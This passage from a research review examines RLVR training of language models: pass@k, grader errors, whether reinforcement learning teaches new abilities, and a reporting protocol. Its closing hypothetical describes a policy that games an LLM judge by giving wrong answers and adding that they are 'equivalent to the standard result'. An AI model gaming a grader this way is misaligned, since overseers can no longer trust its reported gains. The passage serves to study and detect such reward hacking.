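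For example, suppose a benchmark has two questions. The starting model answers each correctly 5% of the time, and the trained model answers one correctly 90% of the time and never gets the other right. Training has raised pass@1 from 5% to 45% but lowered pass@128 from nearly 100% to 50%.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would score 23%. On questions with four options, 16 random guesses would score 99%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to questions that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such questions. On AIME 2024, it had at least one for five of six, excluding an unclear case. Guessing evidently doesn't explain most of these successes, though six AIME questions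 is a very small sample.

Grader errors build up in the same way. If a judge accepts 1% of wrong answers at random, a model that is always wrong will score 72% at $k$ = 128. A judge that is good enough for pass@1 can therefore be useless for large $k$. Programming benchmarks are safer only if their tests are thorough. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, lowered pass@$k$ by as much as 19% to 29%.

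Later results support both sides. Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model failed on them when it always chose the most likely next token, but it solved each one at least once in 64 random attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% through training. They had the starting model write the solutions, and substituted the trained model's top token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the starting model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

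Each borrowed token changes everything that the starting model writes next, so needing only a few of them doesn't mean that training taught very little. When the researchers kept the opening word and used the starting model's own first choice at the other positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Training had taught the model to make choices that the starting model didn't reliably make.

The mixture of the two models also solved more problems at $k$ = 256 than the trained model (67.5% compared with 61.4%), so the gain in accuracy doesn't require losing as much variety as the trained model lost.

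The clearest evidence for new ability comes from the puzzles used by Sun and colleagues, where pass@128 rose from 0% to almost 100% with a checker that leaves little room for guessing. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that models can acquire new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* reports that pass@32 on hard olympiad problems rose from 16% to 36% in an OLMo model trained on puzzles, without any added mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning accounted for 7 of those 20 percentage points.

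Much of the dispute is about when a model counts as already able to solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will usually fail at $k$ = 128 and almost always succeed at $k$ = 100,000. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution if $k$ were astronomically large. So pass@k measures which problems a model can solve within $k$ attempts, and no finite number of failures proves that it can't solve a problem.

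*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a sensible way to read the whole curve. If the trained model is ahead of the starting model at $k$ = 1 but level or behind at large $k$, training has mainly made existing solutions more frequent. If it solves problems that the starting model failed with the same large budget, training has expanded the range of problems the model can solve. Ordinary RLVR seldom does this because a problem with no correct rollout gives no training signal. Sun and colleagues addressed this with partial credit, and the curriculum paper does so by ordering the training problems.

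The evidence fits the view that most RLVR gains on standard benchmarks are gains in reliability, but that reinforcement learning can teach new methods when the training provides a way to reach them.

### What a study should report

Outsiders can run few of these tests unless researchers publish the necessary details. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol, which the table simplifies slightly.

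| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Name, version, extraction settings and coverage; how finely it judges and its output limit; the grader used for evaluation, separately |
| Grader errors | False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; tests with adversarial answers; the share of invalid verdicts |
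| Training | An oracle reward beside the training reward; the final and best checkpoints; pass@k with pass@1; results across seeds; no reliance on entropy as a sign of health |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; runs with random and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model and a contamination test; results by problem and category |
| Training without reference answers | How often the rewards are correct, as well as the labels |
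| Data and release | Checked reference answers; copied training data filtered by true reward; published verdicts and code |

Measuring the grader's errors at the start and end of training is probably the most valuable item in the protocol. In Su's case, the rise in the false positive rate alone would have exposed the problem. The protocol includes publishing the grader's verdicts but not the answers. Researchers should publish the answers too, so that others can regrade them.

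Another reason for the protocol is that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 training studies, 44 rely on Qwen models. Few policies have more than 32 billion parameters, most tasks are mathematical, and several central results rest on one seed or one pairing of policy and judge.

### A hypothetical jump from start to verdict

Suppose a team trains a model on short science questions, with an LLM judge supplying the reward. The same judge grades a held-out set of 200 questions. It accepts 40 answers at step 300 and 120 at step 420, so the score rises from 20% to 60%. The standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, so the 40-point rise is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions.

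The team reads 30 of the newly accepted answers. About half are right, and the others give a wrong value and add that it is "equivalent to the standard result". The judge can therefore be exploited, but some of the gain may be real.

Next, a program compares all the answers with the references, using lenient extraction, and the team checks the unclear cases by hand.

| Answers out of 200 | Before | After |
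|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted by the judge | 38 | 80 |
| Right, rejected by the judge | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong, accepted by the judge | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong, rejected by the judge | 148 | 76 |

Wrong answers account for 38 of the 80 additional acceptances. Another eight come from the judge rejecting fewer right answers, probably because the policy now states them more clearly. The remaining 34 come from a rise in right answers from 50 to 84. An unrelated grader counted 52 and 87 right answers, close to these figures.

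The team then gives the starting model three worked examples and a clearer prompt, and it gets 70 answers right. The trained model still leads by 14 answers, or seven points, with a standard error of about five points. The test is too small to confirm the difference, so the team writes 1,000 new questions about recent findings. With the better prompt, the starting model scores 34%, and the trained model scores 40%. The standard error of this six-point difference is 2.2 points, so a real gain is likely.

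Three runs with random rewards leave the score on the new questions unchanged. Three new runs with the original judge all raise that score by five to seven points. But the score given by the judge jumps in only two of them, so the real gain recurs more reliably than the exploit.

Finally, the team looks at the new questions that the trained model usually gets right and the starting model usually gets wrong. Given 64 attempts at each, the starting model answers nine out of ten of these questions correctly at least once. The team reads a sample of those correct answers and finds mostly sound reasoning, so it has little evidence that training gave the model new abilities.

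Of the original 40 points, 19 came from wrong answers that the judge accepted, four from right answers that it had previously rejected, and ten from abilities that a better prompt also brings out. The remaining seven shrink to about six on the larger test. The team should report a six-point gain in reliability and repair the judge. It should then train again from the starting model, because the current policy still writes the phrase that led the judge to accept wrong answers.
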